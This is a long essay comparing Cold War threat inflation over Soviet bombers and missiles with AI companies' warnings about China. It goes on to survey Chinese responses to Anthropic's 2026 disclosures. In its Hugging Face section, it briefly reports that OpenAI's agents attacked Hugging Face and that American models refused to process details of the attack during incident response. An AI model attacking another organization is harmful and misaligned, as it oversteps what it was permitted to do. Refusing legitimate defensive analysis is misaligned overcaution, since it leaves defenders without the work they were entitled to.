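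The records also help assess critics' charge that the AI companies engage in threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as greater than the available evidence supports. A wrong forecast doesn't prove threat inflation, because the forecaster may have had little evidence and good reason to worry.

### The war scare of 1948

In March 1948, American leaders warned that the Soviet Union might soon go to war. The historian Frank Kofsky later argued that they had manufactured the danger for different reasons. According to the Kirkus review of his book *Harry S. Truman and the War Scare of 1948*, Kofsky claimed that Secretary of State George Marshall wanted Congress to pay for Europe's recovery, Defense Secretary James Forrestal wanted to save the failing aircraft industry and enlarge the Pentagon's budget, and President Truman wanted to be re-elected.

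As evidence, Kofsky cites the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia, which the State Department had regarded as routine and defensive before the administration presented it as a threat. Officials also gave Congress impossibly high figures for Soviet aircraft production. General Lucius Clay sent an ominous telegram from Berlin about Soviet intentions. The intelligence agencies ignored it, but Congress and the press took it seriously. Federal spending on aircraft then rose by 57% and the Pentagon's budget by 30%.

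Historians disagree about the motives. History News Network reports that Robert Ferrell rejects Kofsky's evidence and thinks Truman was "scared stiff", citing a letter in which Truman told his wife that war might start within thirty days. T. Michael Ruddy accepts Kofsky's basic argument, while Publishers Weekly found it unconvincing in its review of Kofsky's *Harry S. Truman and the War Scare of 1948*. The letter is good evidence that Truman believed in the danger, since exaggerating it to his wife would not have helped him in Congress, but he could still have let his officials exaggerate it.

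Kofsky also overstates how reassuring the intelligence was. According to the publisher's summary at Powell's, virtually every report said the Soviets were too exhausted to attack. But Garthoff's history of the CIA's work, *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, describes estimates from 1946 onward that stressed the danger of a Soviet attack. He adds that the CIA had little influence then and that its estimates mostly followed the politicians' alarm.

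The aircraft makers gained a great deal from the scare, but Kofsky presents officials as its main instigators. Pressure for more bombers also predated the scare. In January 1948, a presidential commission on air policy had called for 120 more bombers than Truman thought advisable, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012). The episode is therefore better evidence that politicians rescued the industry than that they were under its control.

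### The bomber gap

At a Soviet air show in July 1955, the same ten heavy bombers flew past the reviewing stand six times. Arms Control Wonk writes that American observers extrapolated Soviet production rates from the display, and that the push to build more American bombers intensified.

From 1955 to 1957, American intelligence projected that the Soviet Union would have 700 to 800 heavy bombers. Garthoff reports that the Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus about 50 used as tankers. The projections came from the U.S. Air Force, and the CIA and the other agencies at first accepted them. The CIA then studied the Soviet aircraft factories using photographs from U-2 spy planes and other technical intelligence.

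By May 1957, CIA analysts doubted the forecast that the Soviet Union would have 800 heavy bombers by mid-1960. CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957) put 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears, the two Soviet heavy bombers, in operational units. The previous estimate had projected about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears by mid-1957. The analysts nevertheless recommended waiting for more evidence instead of issuing a partial correction.

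The correction came in stages. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, written for the White House by the president's son, compares the estimates. The 1957 estimate forecast that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers in 1960, and the 1958 estimate cut that to 100 to 200. By then, politicians had been arguing publicly about the larger numbers for years.

### The missile gap

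The next alarm was about intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. The Soviet Union tested its first in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. In December, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union might have up to 500 ICBMs by mid-1961, but it had four by then.

Garthoff's figures show that American intelligence made large errors in both directions.

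| Soviet weapon | American forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers | 700–800 (1955–57) | At most 150, plus about 50 tankers |
| ICBMs, mid-1961 | Up to 500 (December 1957) | 4 |
| ICBMs, mid-1965 | Up to 1,200 (Air Force only, December 1960) | 209 |
| Jet medium bombers | About 700 by 1958 | More than twice that by 1960 |
| Medium- and intermediate-range missile launchers | 250 by mid-1961, then no growth (1960) | 709 in 1964 |

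The agencies disagreed most about Soviet ICBMs. CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) records the forecasts made the year before. The Army and Navy expected 50 ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961, the CIA 150 and the Air Force 200. For mid-1963, they expected 200, 400 and 700 respectively.

Each forecast suited the service that made it. The Air Force would have operated many of the bombers and missiles bought to close a gap, and the Army and Navy competed with it for money. But the Army and Navy's low forecasts were the closest to the truth. A forecaster's interest is therefore a reason to check a forecast, but it doesn't show whether the forecast is wrong.

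Politicians and journalists made the alarm public. John F. Kennedy, then a senator, spoke of a "missile gap" in August 1958 while preparing for re-election. The encyclopedia article *Missile gap* adds that in 1959 the columnist Joseph Alsop cited classified intelligence that the Soviet Union might have 1,500 missiles by 1963, against 130 American ones. The Soviet figure was more than twice even the Air Force's forecast for 1963, as recorded in the CIA's notes.

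Contractors had a less public role in the estimates. The CIA consulted 40 outside advisers on missiles in 1958 and 1959, from industry, universities and other parts of the government, according to an internal review in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). Any adviser whose company built missiles stood to gain from a high forecast, but also knew how missiles are made. The review attributes the error mainly to a lack of evidence. The CIA might prefer that explanation for its own mistake, but records from the time support it.

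In a draft briefing note from February 1961, the CIA's chief estimator, Sherman Kent, wrote that the evidence on Soviet production and deployment was fragmentary. He would have preferred to give no numbers, but thought the threat was too important to leave them out. The agency was also under political pressure, and according to a CIA history (1975), White House and congressional concern led it to schedule three major estimates for late 1959.

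The estimators also leaned towards the worst plausible case. As Garthoff explains, they thought an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only lead America to buy more weapons than it needed. They seldom considered that the Soviet Union might respond to those weapons, so their approach left out the security dilemma.

But caution alone can't explain why the agencies underestimated medium bombers and shorter-range missiles. Garthoff thinks American analysts assumed that Soviet planners shared their priorities. The analysts worried most about weapons that could hit the United States, and didn't see why Moscow wanted so many weapons for use against Europe and the American bases nearby. Anyone simply trying to make the Soviet Union look strong would have exaggerated these weapons too.

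Satellite photographs largely ended the argument in 1961. Although the Air Force continued to dissent, American intelligence cut its estimate that September to between 10 and 25 operational Soviet launchers, which was still too high.

### Khrushchev's boasts

Khrushchev, then the Soviet leader, helped cause the alarm by boasting about his missiles. The CIA's review lists his policy statements and private conversations with American officials among the influences on the agency's estimates. Soviet secrecy made the boasts hard to disprove. He may have meant to deter an American attack or win concessions, but his boasts also helped Americans who wanted more missiles make their case.

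Khrushchev did tell the truth about the size of his military. In January 1960 he put Soviet manpower at 3,624,000 and announced that he would cut it by a third. The American estimate at the time was 4,325,000. Allen Dulles, the CIA director, ordered a review, and the agency pressed the American armed services to justify their figures in detail, which in many cases they couldn't do. By May, American intelligence had accepted Khrushchev's number as "substantially correct".

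Although their rival was known to boast, the Americans came to believe the disclosure because they could check it against their own evidence and because Dulles was willing to question figures his colleagues had used for years.

### Team B and the Committee on the Present Danger

By 1971, the Soviet Union had built a large missile force, with the 1,450 ICBMs that the Air Force had once predicted for 1966. The argument then turned to what Soviet leaders wanted to do with them.

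In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let a group of outside experts known as Team B reassess the intelligence on Soviet strategic aims. They concluded that the CIA had underestimated Moscow's drive for military superiority. Garthoff points out that the Air Force had been making a similar argument in its dissents since around 1960. The Committee on the Present Danger, a lobby group also founded in 1976, publicized the warning. The former official Paul Nitze belonged to both groups.

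These campaigns relied more on former officials and academics than on arms makers. Their claims were also harder to refute than the missile gap, because satellite photographs can show how many launchers a country has but not what it intends. One related dispute was partly testable. The Air Force argued that a new Soviet bomber, the Backfire, had some ability to reach the United States, while the CIA expected Moscow to use it closer to home. According to Garthoff, the CIA was right.

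Some Americans feared that reassurance would be dangerous. *Soviet Perceptions of the United States* (Schwartz, 1980) describes Uri Ra'anan's worry that Soviet researchers were reporting America's troubles so carefully that their leaders would see the country as a "paper tiger". Ra'anan wanted occasional, unpredictable shows of American strength. If he was right, even exaggerated warnings about the Soviet threat might have been useful, because they showed that Americans were still willing to compete.

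### What Soviet specialists believed

Soviet doctrine already had an explanation for American hostility. In its crudest form, under Stalin, it held that a small group of Wall Street financiers ran the United States for their own profit. Later versions gave a large role to the "military-industrial complex", meaning arms makers, senior officers and the officials and scientists who worked with them. Arms spending supposedly helped the whole capitalist economy, so business as a whole would want the arms race to continue. A reader who believed this would expect an arms maker to warn about the Soviet Union and would learn nothing new from the warning.

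Specialists at the Institute of the USA and Canada, which opened in Moscow in 1967 under Georgi Arbatov, developed a more detailed picture. Schwartz studied what they published between 1970 and 1976. Arbatov estimated that only about 50 of America's 500 largest corporations were connected with military work. The others suffered from the inflation and taxes that military spending caused, and many had turned against the Vietnam War. In this account, most of American business had good reason to want better relations with Moscow.

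The specialists also noticed that the American armed services wanted different things. According to Vitaly Zhurkin, during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks the Air Force was willing to limit missile defenses, which belonged to the Army, but not bombers or ICBMs. The Navy would limit bombers and ICBMs but not submarines. The Army would limit bombers, ICBMs and submarines but not missile defenses. Zhurkin concluded that the military-industrial complex was not unified.

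Soviet writers saw American warnings about the Soviet threat largely as part of the budget process. Oleshuk, a specialist, described a noisy campaign that came around every year when the Pentagon wanted money from Congress. Arbatov compared the campaigns' yearly return to that of the cherry blossoms in Washington. They still thought the warnings did harm, but they didn't treat each one as new evidence of American intentions.

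The Jackson Amendment surprised them much more. Congress passed it in 1974, making trade benefits for the Soviet Union depend on freer emigration. The administration opposed it, as did about 240 big American companies by the count of Daniel Kraminov, a Soviet editor. On the old theory, it should have failed. Kraminov concluded that in this case the industrialists had money but not power. Soviet specialists began to study Congress more closely, which shows they could revise their beliefs when events contradicted them.

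Schwartz warns against treating these writings as the view of the whole Soviet government. He did not study the Ministry of Defense or the top Party leaders. The institute's specialists wrote to win arguments in Moscow. They owed their influence and their trips abroad to détente, the easing of tensions between the two countries, so they had an interest in finding Americans Moscow could deal with. Soviet intelligence may have been less relaxed. Garthoff finds that the limited evidence suggests it considerably exaggerated the West's belligerence and military strength.

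### Whether the rhetoric changed Soviet policy

The timing gives little support to the idea that American alarm directly drove Soviet policy. The CIA later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 to deploy only a small force of their first ICBMs and wait for a better model. Less than two years later, while Americans were still warning of a missile gap, Khrushchev announced his troop cuts. A government frightened mainly by American speeches would presumably have built missiles faster and kept its troops.

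American weapons better explain some of what Moscow did build. Garthoff connects the large Soviet force of medium bombers and shorter-range missiles with the American and NATO nuclear forces based close to Soviet territory. The American and NATO forces threatened the Soviet Union regardless of what anyone in Washington said about them.

Soviet specialists also judged Robert McNamara, the defense secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, more by his deeds than by his words. In 1966 McNamara said that a country could reach a point where more military hardware no longer made it more secure, and that the United States had reached it. The specialists respected this argument. But Schwartz quotes a later study in which some of them complained that McNamara had continued the arms race "even more zealously than his predecessors".

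Words could still matter when they came from someone who, unlike an arms maker, controlled the weapons. Two military analysts at Arbatov's institute wrote that Defense Secretary James Schlesinger's endorsement of limited nuclear war gave grounds for suspicion and distrust.

Industry rhetoric could also have contributed to the Soviet response indirectly, by helping persuade Congress to buy bombers that then worried Moscow. How much it contributed is hard to judge, because the Korean War and Sputnik would have increased American military spending anyway.

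It could also have influenced arguments inside the Soviet Union. Schwartz thought that tension strengthened the hardliners in both capitals, and recommended that Washington avoid undermining the moderates in Moscow. In support, he cited the political scientist Franklyn Griffiths, who found that Soviet writers with a more perceptive picture of the United States were usually less hostile to it and more inclined to seek agreements.

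That is a correlation, and the causation may be reversed, since a writer who already wanted an agreement had reason to look for divisions among Americans. Neither Schwartz's account nor Griffiths's rule shows that contractors' statements caused the moderates to lose an argument. The statements probably gave hardliners another example of something they already believed. Weapons, official doctrine and acts of Congress probably did more to change Soviet judgments.

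Even the moderates did not expect American goodwill. Arbatov wrote that American policy would always be anti-socialist, so calling it "friendly" or "hostile" was the wrong place to start. He attributed American cooperation to necessity. Moscow could therefore sign an arms agreement without trusting American motives, as long as it believed the United States needed the agreement too.

### How far the comparison with AI companies goes

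Like the arms makers, AI companies can profit when their government fears a rival. They also disagree among themselves, as Nvidia and Anthropic do over chip sales to China. A careful reader in Beijing could learn from that disagreement, as Zhurkin did from the quarrel over arms limits.

But the arms makers published no safety disclosures about their weapons that might have reassured Moscow. The Cold War can therefore suggest how little effect hostile company rhetoric had by itself, but it can't show whether such rhetoric makes readers distrust a reassuring document from the same company.

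The commercial motives differ too. Arms makers sold mainly to their own government, so a larger Soviet threat could mean larger orders. AI companies sell mostly to businesses and the public, and some Chinese customers would gladly pay them. Anthropic gave up revenue by refusing to serve Chinese-owned companies, while American bomber manufacturers had no Soviet sales to lose. But AI companies also have a reason to attack their foreign rivals that the arms makers lacked, because Chinese models compete with theirs for customers and Soviet manufacturers did not compete for U.S. Air Force orders.

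Some claims about Chinese AI are easier to check than the missile gap was. Anyone with enough computing power can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it, while Americans waited years for satellites to count Soviet launchers. Claims about what China would do with a lead in AI are more like Team B's claims about Soviet intentions, because no test of a model can settle them.

The AI companies' requests can also affect the rival more directly than the arms makers' did. Arms makers wanted Washington to buy more weapons, but those weapons would worry Moscow only once the United States had built and deployed them. A chip control of the kind Anthropic supports can cut off a Chinese developer's supply the day it takes effect.

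## How Chinese officials, state media and scholars read the companies

Chinese readers have had many safety reports from AI companies to judge, whereas Moscow's specialists on America never had one from an arms maker. Chinese readers wrote about these reports at length after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Most of the writers seem to have believed what the companies disclosed, but few seem to have felt safer because of it.

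### When ministries answer a company

Chinese ministries mostly argue with Washington, but officials have sometimes answered a company.

| Date | Who replied | What prompted the reply | Whose claims it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Chinese Embassy in Washington | An OpenAI report on Chinese propaganda | OpenAI's |
| July 27 and September 9, 2026 | Commerce Ministry | U.S. government accusations of distillation | Washington's |
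| September 14, 2026 | Foreign Ministry | Amodei's essay on pacing | Amodei's |
| After the rule came out | Foreign Ministry | The rule on renting computing power | Washington's |

In June, OpenAI reported that Chinese propagandists had tried to use ChatGPT to turn Americans against President Trump's tariffs and to interfere in the debate over data centers, with little effect. The Chinese embassy said it was not familiar with the research but opposed "any groundless attacks or slander against China", according to Washinmura's *OpenAI* (2026).

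Chinese officials have answered a company in two cases, both when there was no new American measure to object to. Once Washington has acted, they address Washington, even if a company made the accusation first. Anthropic published its claims about distillation in February, but the Commerce Ministry did not reply until July, after the White House had taken them up. These cases are too few to establish a rule, but they are consistent with the Chinese government caring about the companies mainly because they affect American policy.

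Officials also criticize the United States without being asked about a company. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, a top Chinese security official accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere, according to the Associated Press article *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026).

### The Global Times article of September 14

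The state-backed Global Times gave the essay much more attention than the Foreign Ministry did. Its reporters counted 12 mentions of China in the essay and interviewed three Chinese experts for *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*.

The count is weak evidence because Amodei could hardly discuss global coordination without naming China, and the newspaper did not separate the passages that call for restrictions from those that call for cooperation. Better evidence is a sentence the newspaper quotes, in which Amodei wrote that his measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years.

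The article also includes Xiang Ligang's complaint that Amodei wants both China's cooperation and a wider lead over it. Xiang added that Amodei was expressing the views of some American officials. If Chinese officials read Amodei the same way, they would treat his essay as information about Washington as well as Anthropic.

The other two experts discussed motives. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Chinese open models were challenging Anthropic's closed ones on cost, performance and appeal to developers, so Amodei wanted restrictions that would protect his company's advantage. Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics research at an institute in Shenzhen and, according to the newspaper, once worked with Amodei, said that people who believe AI will decide national security start to see an AI company as "strategic infrastructure". In his view, the company then matters more to policymakers, new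 competitors find it harder to enter the market, and investors value it more highly.

Liu's argument undermines safety disclosures more than Xiao's does. Xiao's argument explains why Anthropic might want to restrict China, but not why Amodei would let outside evaluators into his own company. Liu's argument implies that almost any report that a model is dangerous helps the company that publishes it, so even a completely accurate report serves as advertising. But both experts describe incentives, and neither offers evidence of what Amodei thinks.

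The newspaper did not mention the embedded evaluators. Someone who read only this article would learn what Amodei wanted done to China but not that he had accepted inspection for Anthropic. Much of the article's skepticism comes from Western sources. It cites the BBC, The Atlantic and the American investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who accused Amodei of wanting to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

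Other state newspapers were similarly suspicious. In a separate editorial, the Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to Reuters' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. China Daily described it as an attempt to hold back China's advance, win favorable policies in Washington and keep investors enthusiastic. But China Daily also advised the two countries to cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. With a summit ten days away, state media could attack Amodei and still leave room for an agreement about safety.

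### Fudan's study of the "safety narrative"

Five researchers at a Fudan University center on AI governance examined Anthropic's disclosures more closely in *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). The study appeared on June 17, 13 days after Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report on AI systems that help build their successors. The study's web page links to an original on the Chinese messaging platform WeChat, so it was probably meant for Chinese readers first.

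According to the researchers, Anthropic built its safety narrative in stages. It first took military work and publicized the limits it placed on that work. It then published regular reports on the misuse of its models, and later withheld Mythos Preview from the public. In March 2026 it set up a research institute, which turned the company's positions into policy proposals.

The researchers repeat Anthropic's figure that Claude writes over 80% of the company's merged code, cautioning only that lines of code are not the same as productivity. They don't claim that Anthropic invented the dangers, but they object that such figures serve both as a warning to the public that AI is automating its own development and as evidence to investors that Anthropic is ahead. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing on June 1, three days before it published the report.

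The researchers describe Anthropic as having called on laboratories to slow down or pause, and see a contradiction in its release of a new model, Fable 5, five days later. The timing is suggestive, but they make too much of it. In the sentence they quote, Anthropic says only that it would be good for the world "to have the option", and a company can want everyone to have that option while still releasing models. The researchers also point out that Amodei did not sign the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. Anthropic's current position could be opportunism, or he could have changed his mind as the models improved.

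They are more convincing about verification. Inspectors can look for missile silos, but a company can train a model in a private data center without outsiders knowing. Anthropic acknowledged that checking a pause would be harder than checking nuclear arms, and no independent body was able to verify one. In May the Pentagon had announced agreements to run eight companies' AI on its classified networks, which moved more of the industry's work out of public view.

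The researchers also observe that Anthropic's two limits on military use mainly protect Americans. They cite a Financial Times report that the company sent six engineers to the National Security Agency (NSA) to help it use Mythos and design offensive cyber operations. A Chinese reader would probably worry more about those engineers than about the stock market listing. A commercial motive is a reason to doubt a warning, but the NSA's involvement suggests that the warning is true and that the model might be used against China.

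Science and Technology Daily, the state newspaper that had attacked Anthropic's sales ban, has made both complaints. In May, it attributed Anthropic's policy demands partly to "anxiety over market competition" (Science and Technology Daily, 2026). In July, its article *Who Is Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?* (2026) used the NSA report as evidence that the United States was militarizing frontier AI.

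The Fudan researchers, like the Global Times, rely heavily on Western critics. They quote Altman's description of Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing" and objections from the American AI researchers Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun. Anthropic's American competitors and critics had therefore already made much of the case for doubting its warnings.

### Mythos Preview as a warning, an advertisement and a weapon

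The Chinese technology press reacted to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview with something close to grudging respect. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, which translates a range of Chinese commentary from that week, found few observers loudly doubting the model's abilities. Some approved of Anthropic's decision to withhold it. A pseudonymous writer for the technology outlet GeekPark argued that Anthropic had to publicize the threat so that others would defend themselves, but that releasing the model could cause a catastrophe. An anonymous Chinese security researcher thought it made sense to let large companies check their own systems first through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for sharing the model with selected organizations.

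This is the closest thing to reassurance in the Chinese commentary. But it is about Anthropic's care in releasing a dangerous product, and it gives no reason to expect restraint from the U.S. government.

Others saw a sales strategy. Founder Park, a GeekPark subsidiary for entrepreneurs, imagined Amodei collecting "protection money" from companies that wanted Mythos to defend them. The technology account Cyber Zen Heart saw both real concern about safety and a statement about pricing power. Anthropic planned to charge Glasswing members $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, about 67% more than the prices the account gave for Anthropic's previous top model.

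Security specialists were more alarmed. China-based analysts at the consultancy IDC pointed out that Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies use much of the same open-source software in which Mythos had found serious flaws. Glasswing members could find and fix those flaws early, but Anthropic had left out every Chinese security company. IDC overstates the problem a little, because Chinese users can usually install fixes to open-source code too. But until a fix is available, Americans may know about a flaw that Chinese defenders don't know about.

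Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and Glasswing an "astute" move by the United States, according to OODA Loop's *China's cybersecurity industry needs its own Mythos model, 360 founder warns*. He wanted China to build an equivalent of Mythos. Zhou sells security products, so he too gains from alarm. The Chinese analyst whose "Gatling gun" remark Anthropic quoted to Washington was responding to Anthropic's own safety report on the model, and also concluded that China needed an equivalent.

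Both specialists were alarmed because they believed the disclosure. A report detailed enough to show that a company takes a danger seriously also shows a rival how powerful the model is. Such a report might ease the security dilemma, but it worsens it if the rival responds by building a powerful model of its own.

### The Hugging Face incident

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company made a different kind of disclosure, describing its own failure. On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report, and researchers at METR and Redwood Research, two American AI safety organizations, published an independent investigation. Both came with Chinese translations, so the writers evidently wanted readers in China.

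Three days later, Science and Technology Daily ran an account that drew heavily on both reports. ChinaTalk describes the account's language as strong but neutral and technical. None of the Chinese commentators ChinaTalk quotes doubted that the attack had happened, perhaps because a company has little reason to invent an attack that embarrasses it.

Other accounts treated the incident as a contest between countries. Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, to examine its records because American models refused to process details of the attack. Xinhua, the state news agency, wrote that the Chinese model had "saved the day". A Hugging Face executive credited it with helping to contain the attack quickly, but the American podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who reviewed both reports, found no evidence that open models had helped significantly in defending against the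 attack while it was under way.

Some specialists looked for practical lessons instead. Huang Wenhong, who works at a research institute affiliated with the industry ministry, advised treating every AI agent as a potential insider threat. Zhou said that incident reports should separate confirmed facts from speculation and from claims that still lack evidence. This is a constructive response to a disclosure because it implies that such reports are worth having.

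### Beijing's conditions for talks

On August 30, Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, published a long attack on Anthropic. Beijing often uses the account to signal official thinking. According to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), the account's main condition for any "substantive" talks was that Washington first show that American AI companies face the same requirements for safety, disclosure and audits.

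The condition suggests that voluntary disclosure had not satisfied Beijing, but that Beijing saw some value in enforceable disclosure. The writer wanted both countries to agree on what counts as a genuine safety threat, and complained that Anthropic, by treating users in different regions differently, presents commercial competition as a safety issue. This is the clearest case of a Chinese commentator using a company's advocacy as a reason to reject its authority on safety.

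Yuyuantantian also disagreed with the commercial explanation, which the Global Times would favor two weeks later. In the translation ChinaTalk published, the writer says that Anthropic "genuinely believes it is right" and that its lack of self-doubt is the greatest danger. The difference matters for reassurance because a company that only wants money might accept a deal that protects its business, whereas one that believes it must keep China behind would be harder to satisfy.

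### Engineers and users

Some Chinese users evidently trusted Claude as a product without trusting Anthropic's view of China. By April 2026, Chinese users had nicknamed Claude "anti-China AI", but programmers there still liked Claude Code. Staff at Ant and ByteDance were still using Claude in July despite Anthropic's ban.

By September, some engineers were much angrier. On September 13, the day after Amodei's essay, the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote that he trusted neither OpenAI nor Anthropic to make advanced AI cheap and open to everyone. He especially did not want Anthropic to control it, and compared this to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) calls the comparison abhorrent but reports overwhelming support for Liu on Chinese sites popular with technologists. Some commenters called Anthropic "techno-fascist", and others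 dismissed Amodei's talk of major risks as alarmism.

Zhang thinks the Chinese group with the closest contact with American AI researchers is starting to conclude that anti-Chinese ideology is the researchers' only motive. In her account, Chinese technologists believed until recently that they shared utopian hopes and business pragmatism with Americans. They were furious, she says, to learn that some Americans saw themselves as fighting a new Cold War.

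This is the best evidence that advocacy has reduced goodwill toward the companies. But its effect is hard to separate from that of U.S. government actions in the same months, such as accusing Chinese companies of distillation and threatening sanctions. People who comment on a viral post are also not a representative sample of the profession. Liu's main fear was that a few companies would keep the best AI for themselves, and a closed, expensive Claude could have provoked that fear even if Anthropic had never mentioned China.

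### Telling belief from messaging

State media would probably have attacked Amodei's essay whether or not Chinese leaders felt threatened by it, so the attacks are weak evidence of what those leaders believe. Private remarks and statements that don't serve the official line are better evidence.

In August, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that officials in Beijing worried that the United States could use Mythos as an offensive weapon and questioned why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes. The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* adds that officials had discussed with Alibaba and other companies how to reduce the risks of China's own models. Those discussions suggest that the officials' concern about dangerous AI was at least partly sincere, though the unnamed sources may have wanted to influence the coming summit.

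Wu Xinbo, who directs American studies at Fudan University, told Bloomberg that American AI companies could collect customers' data and share it with their government or military. OpenAI had made the same argument about DeepSeek and China in 2025.

An article in the Global Times, a state newspaper, paraphrases Xiao Qian's explanation of Amodei's commercial motives but doesn't quote her directly. Ten days earlier, Xiao (2026) had argued in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* for practical cooperation alongside competition. She thought it remarkable that the two countries had gone more than two years without official talks on AI while incidents multiplied. She may well hold both views, but the Global Times article included only the suspicious one.

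People who give the commercial reading may nevertheless believe it. Zhang writes that political analysts in Beijing look to balance sheets and polls to explain American behavior and often miss how deeply Americans believe what they say. At a conference in Seoul, she told a Chinese attendee who had long worked around AI that Amodei supports export controls because he thinks democracies must lead in a decisive technology. The attendee found this almost too simple to believe.

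Anthropic is just as suspicious of Chinese statements. Its 2028 paper dismissed claims by Chinese officials and state media that chip controls are futile, saying they were "likely angling to influence US policymakers". It gave more weight to Chinese executives who admitted that the chip shortage was hurting them. This is a sensible way to read a rival, and a Chinese reader who applied it to Anthropic would discount the company's warnings about China and believe its admissions about its own models. Many Chinese readers did something close to this.

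Apparently no one has published a survey asking Chinese officials or engineers whether American safety disclosures changed their view of American intentions. No Chinese official seems to have publicly cited a system card as a reason to expect American restraint. Without a record of Chinese trust in American restraint from before the companies' advocacy, nobody can measure how much of that trust the advocacy destroyed.

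### Readers in other countries

European readers are in a different position because some of them got access. According to the Fudan researchers, Anthropic expanded Glasswing on June 2 to about 150 organizations, including NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which could then test some of Anthropic's claims themselves. Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreigners from two newer models. Anthropic and the government later resolved the dispute, but Europeans had seen that their access also depended on the US government.

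British commentators have sometimes treated the US-China rivalry as a distraction. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) says that Washington and Beijing spent a week in July arguing about whose models other countries should use, when the most important news was what a model had done at Hugging Face. Readers who care more about what models do than about the rivalry may find an honest incident report useful, whatever the company has said about China.

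Beijing is competing for support in developing countries. In Shanghai in July, President Xi Jinping called for AI to be "a symphony of international cooperation" and promised to work with Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new organization. When an American company talks about denying technology to rivals, that offer looks more generous, although a country may accept Chinese models simply because they are cheap.

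News outlets outside China also reported Chinese criticism of Amodei. In Russia, Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) repeated the Global Times article. In India, ANI's *Chinese Media dubs Dario Amodeis call to slowdown AI development as hostile* summarized the article alongside Xi's proposals for AI cooperation among the BRICS countries, but also quoted at length Amodei's case for slowing down. Repeating an article doesn't show agreement with it, and there is even less evidence of how officials in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia read the companies.

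## Security concern or commercial interest

Chinese commentators who attribute Amodei's warnings to business rivalry usually point to what he stands to gain. The gain shows that he had a commercial reason to speak, but he may have had other reasons too. The more revealing cases are those in which a company's stated principle and its interest conflict. Five questions help an outsider find them:

- Does the position cost the company money?
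- Did the company hold it before a competitor threatened its business?
- Does the company keep to it when someone else benefits?
- Can outsiders check the evidence?
- Does the company oppose its own government when its principle requires that?

### What six companies gain and lose

The six companies want different things from Washington, and some have much more to lose than others.

| Company | Position on China | Gain | Loss or risk | Result of the tests |
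|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Wants tighter chip controls and refuses Chinese-owned customers | Weaker Chinese competitors and less competition for chips | Several hundred million dollars in sales, by its own figure | Has paid for its position and defied its own government, but keeps much of its evidence private |
| OpenAI | Called DeepSeek state-controlled, but sells to some Chinese-owned companies abroad | Protected markets and government help with infrastructure | Sales in mainland China, where it blocks access | Gives Chinese law less weight when a Chinese-owned company is the customer |
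| Google | Wants "balanced" export controls and sells to Chinese-owned companies in Singapore | Cloud sales abroad | Looser controls also help Gemini's Chinese competitors | Position and interest mostly coincide |
| Microsoft | Signed the July 2026 letter defending legitimate distillation | Cloud customers who want open models | Less protection for the closed models it sells | Has taken too few clear positions to judge |
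| Meta | Signed the same letter | Freedom to use distillation in its own models | Chinese open-weight competitors can use it too | Position and interest mostly coincide |
| Nvidia | Opposes chip controls | Sales to China | Goodwill in Washington | Consistently favors the policy that would sell more chips |

The timing of Anthropic's statements slightly favors a security motive. Amodei proposed denying chips to America's adversaries in October 2024, three months before DeepSeek released R1, so R1's success can't explain the proposal. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) notes that he campaigned harder after the release. OpenAI attacked DeepSeek by name two months after R1 came out. That looks like commercial alarm, but a company concerned only about security would also have had to wait for R1 to exist before warning about it.

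Chip controls also came up long before Anthropic went public. Anthropic filed draft listing papers on June 1, 2026, when Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) counted it among three American companies that might list that year at more than $1 trillion. It listed on November 19 and raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The listing is a more plausible motive for the warnings Anthropic published from June onwards, from which investors could also learn how capable its models were.

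Anthropic has sometimes taken positions that benefit its American rivals. Its ban on Chinese-owned customers left that business to OpenAI and Google. In his Senate testimony, *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) urged the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to use the best models from all the American frontier laboratories and to keep several vendors competing. But he also told the senators that Anthropic was the only frontier company to refuse majority Chinese-owned customers, which was good publicity for the company.

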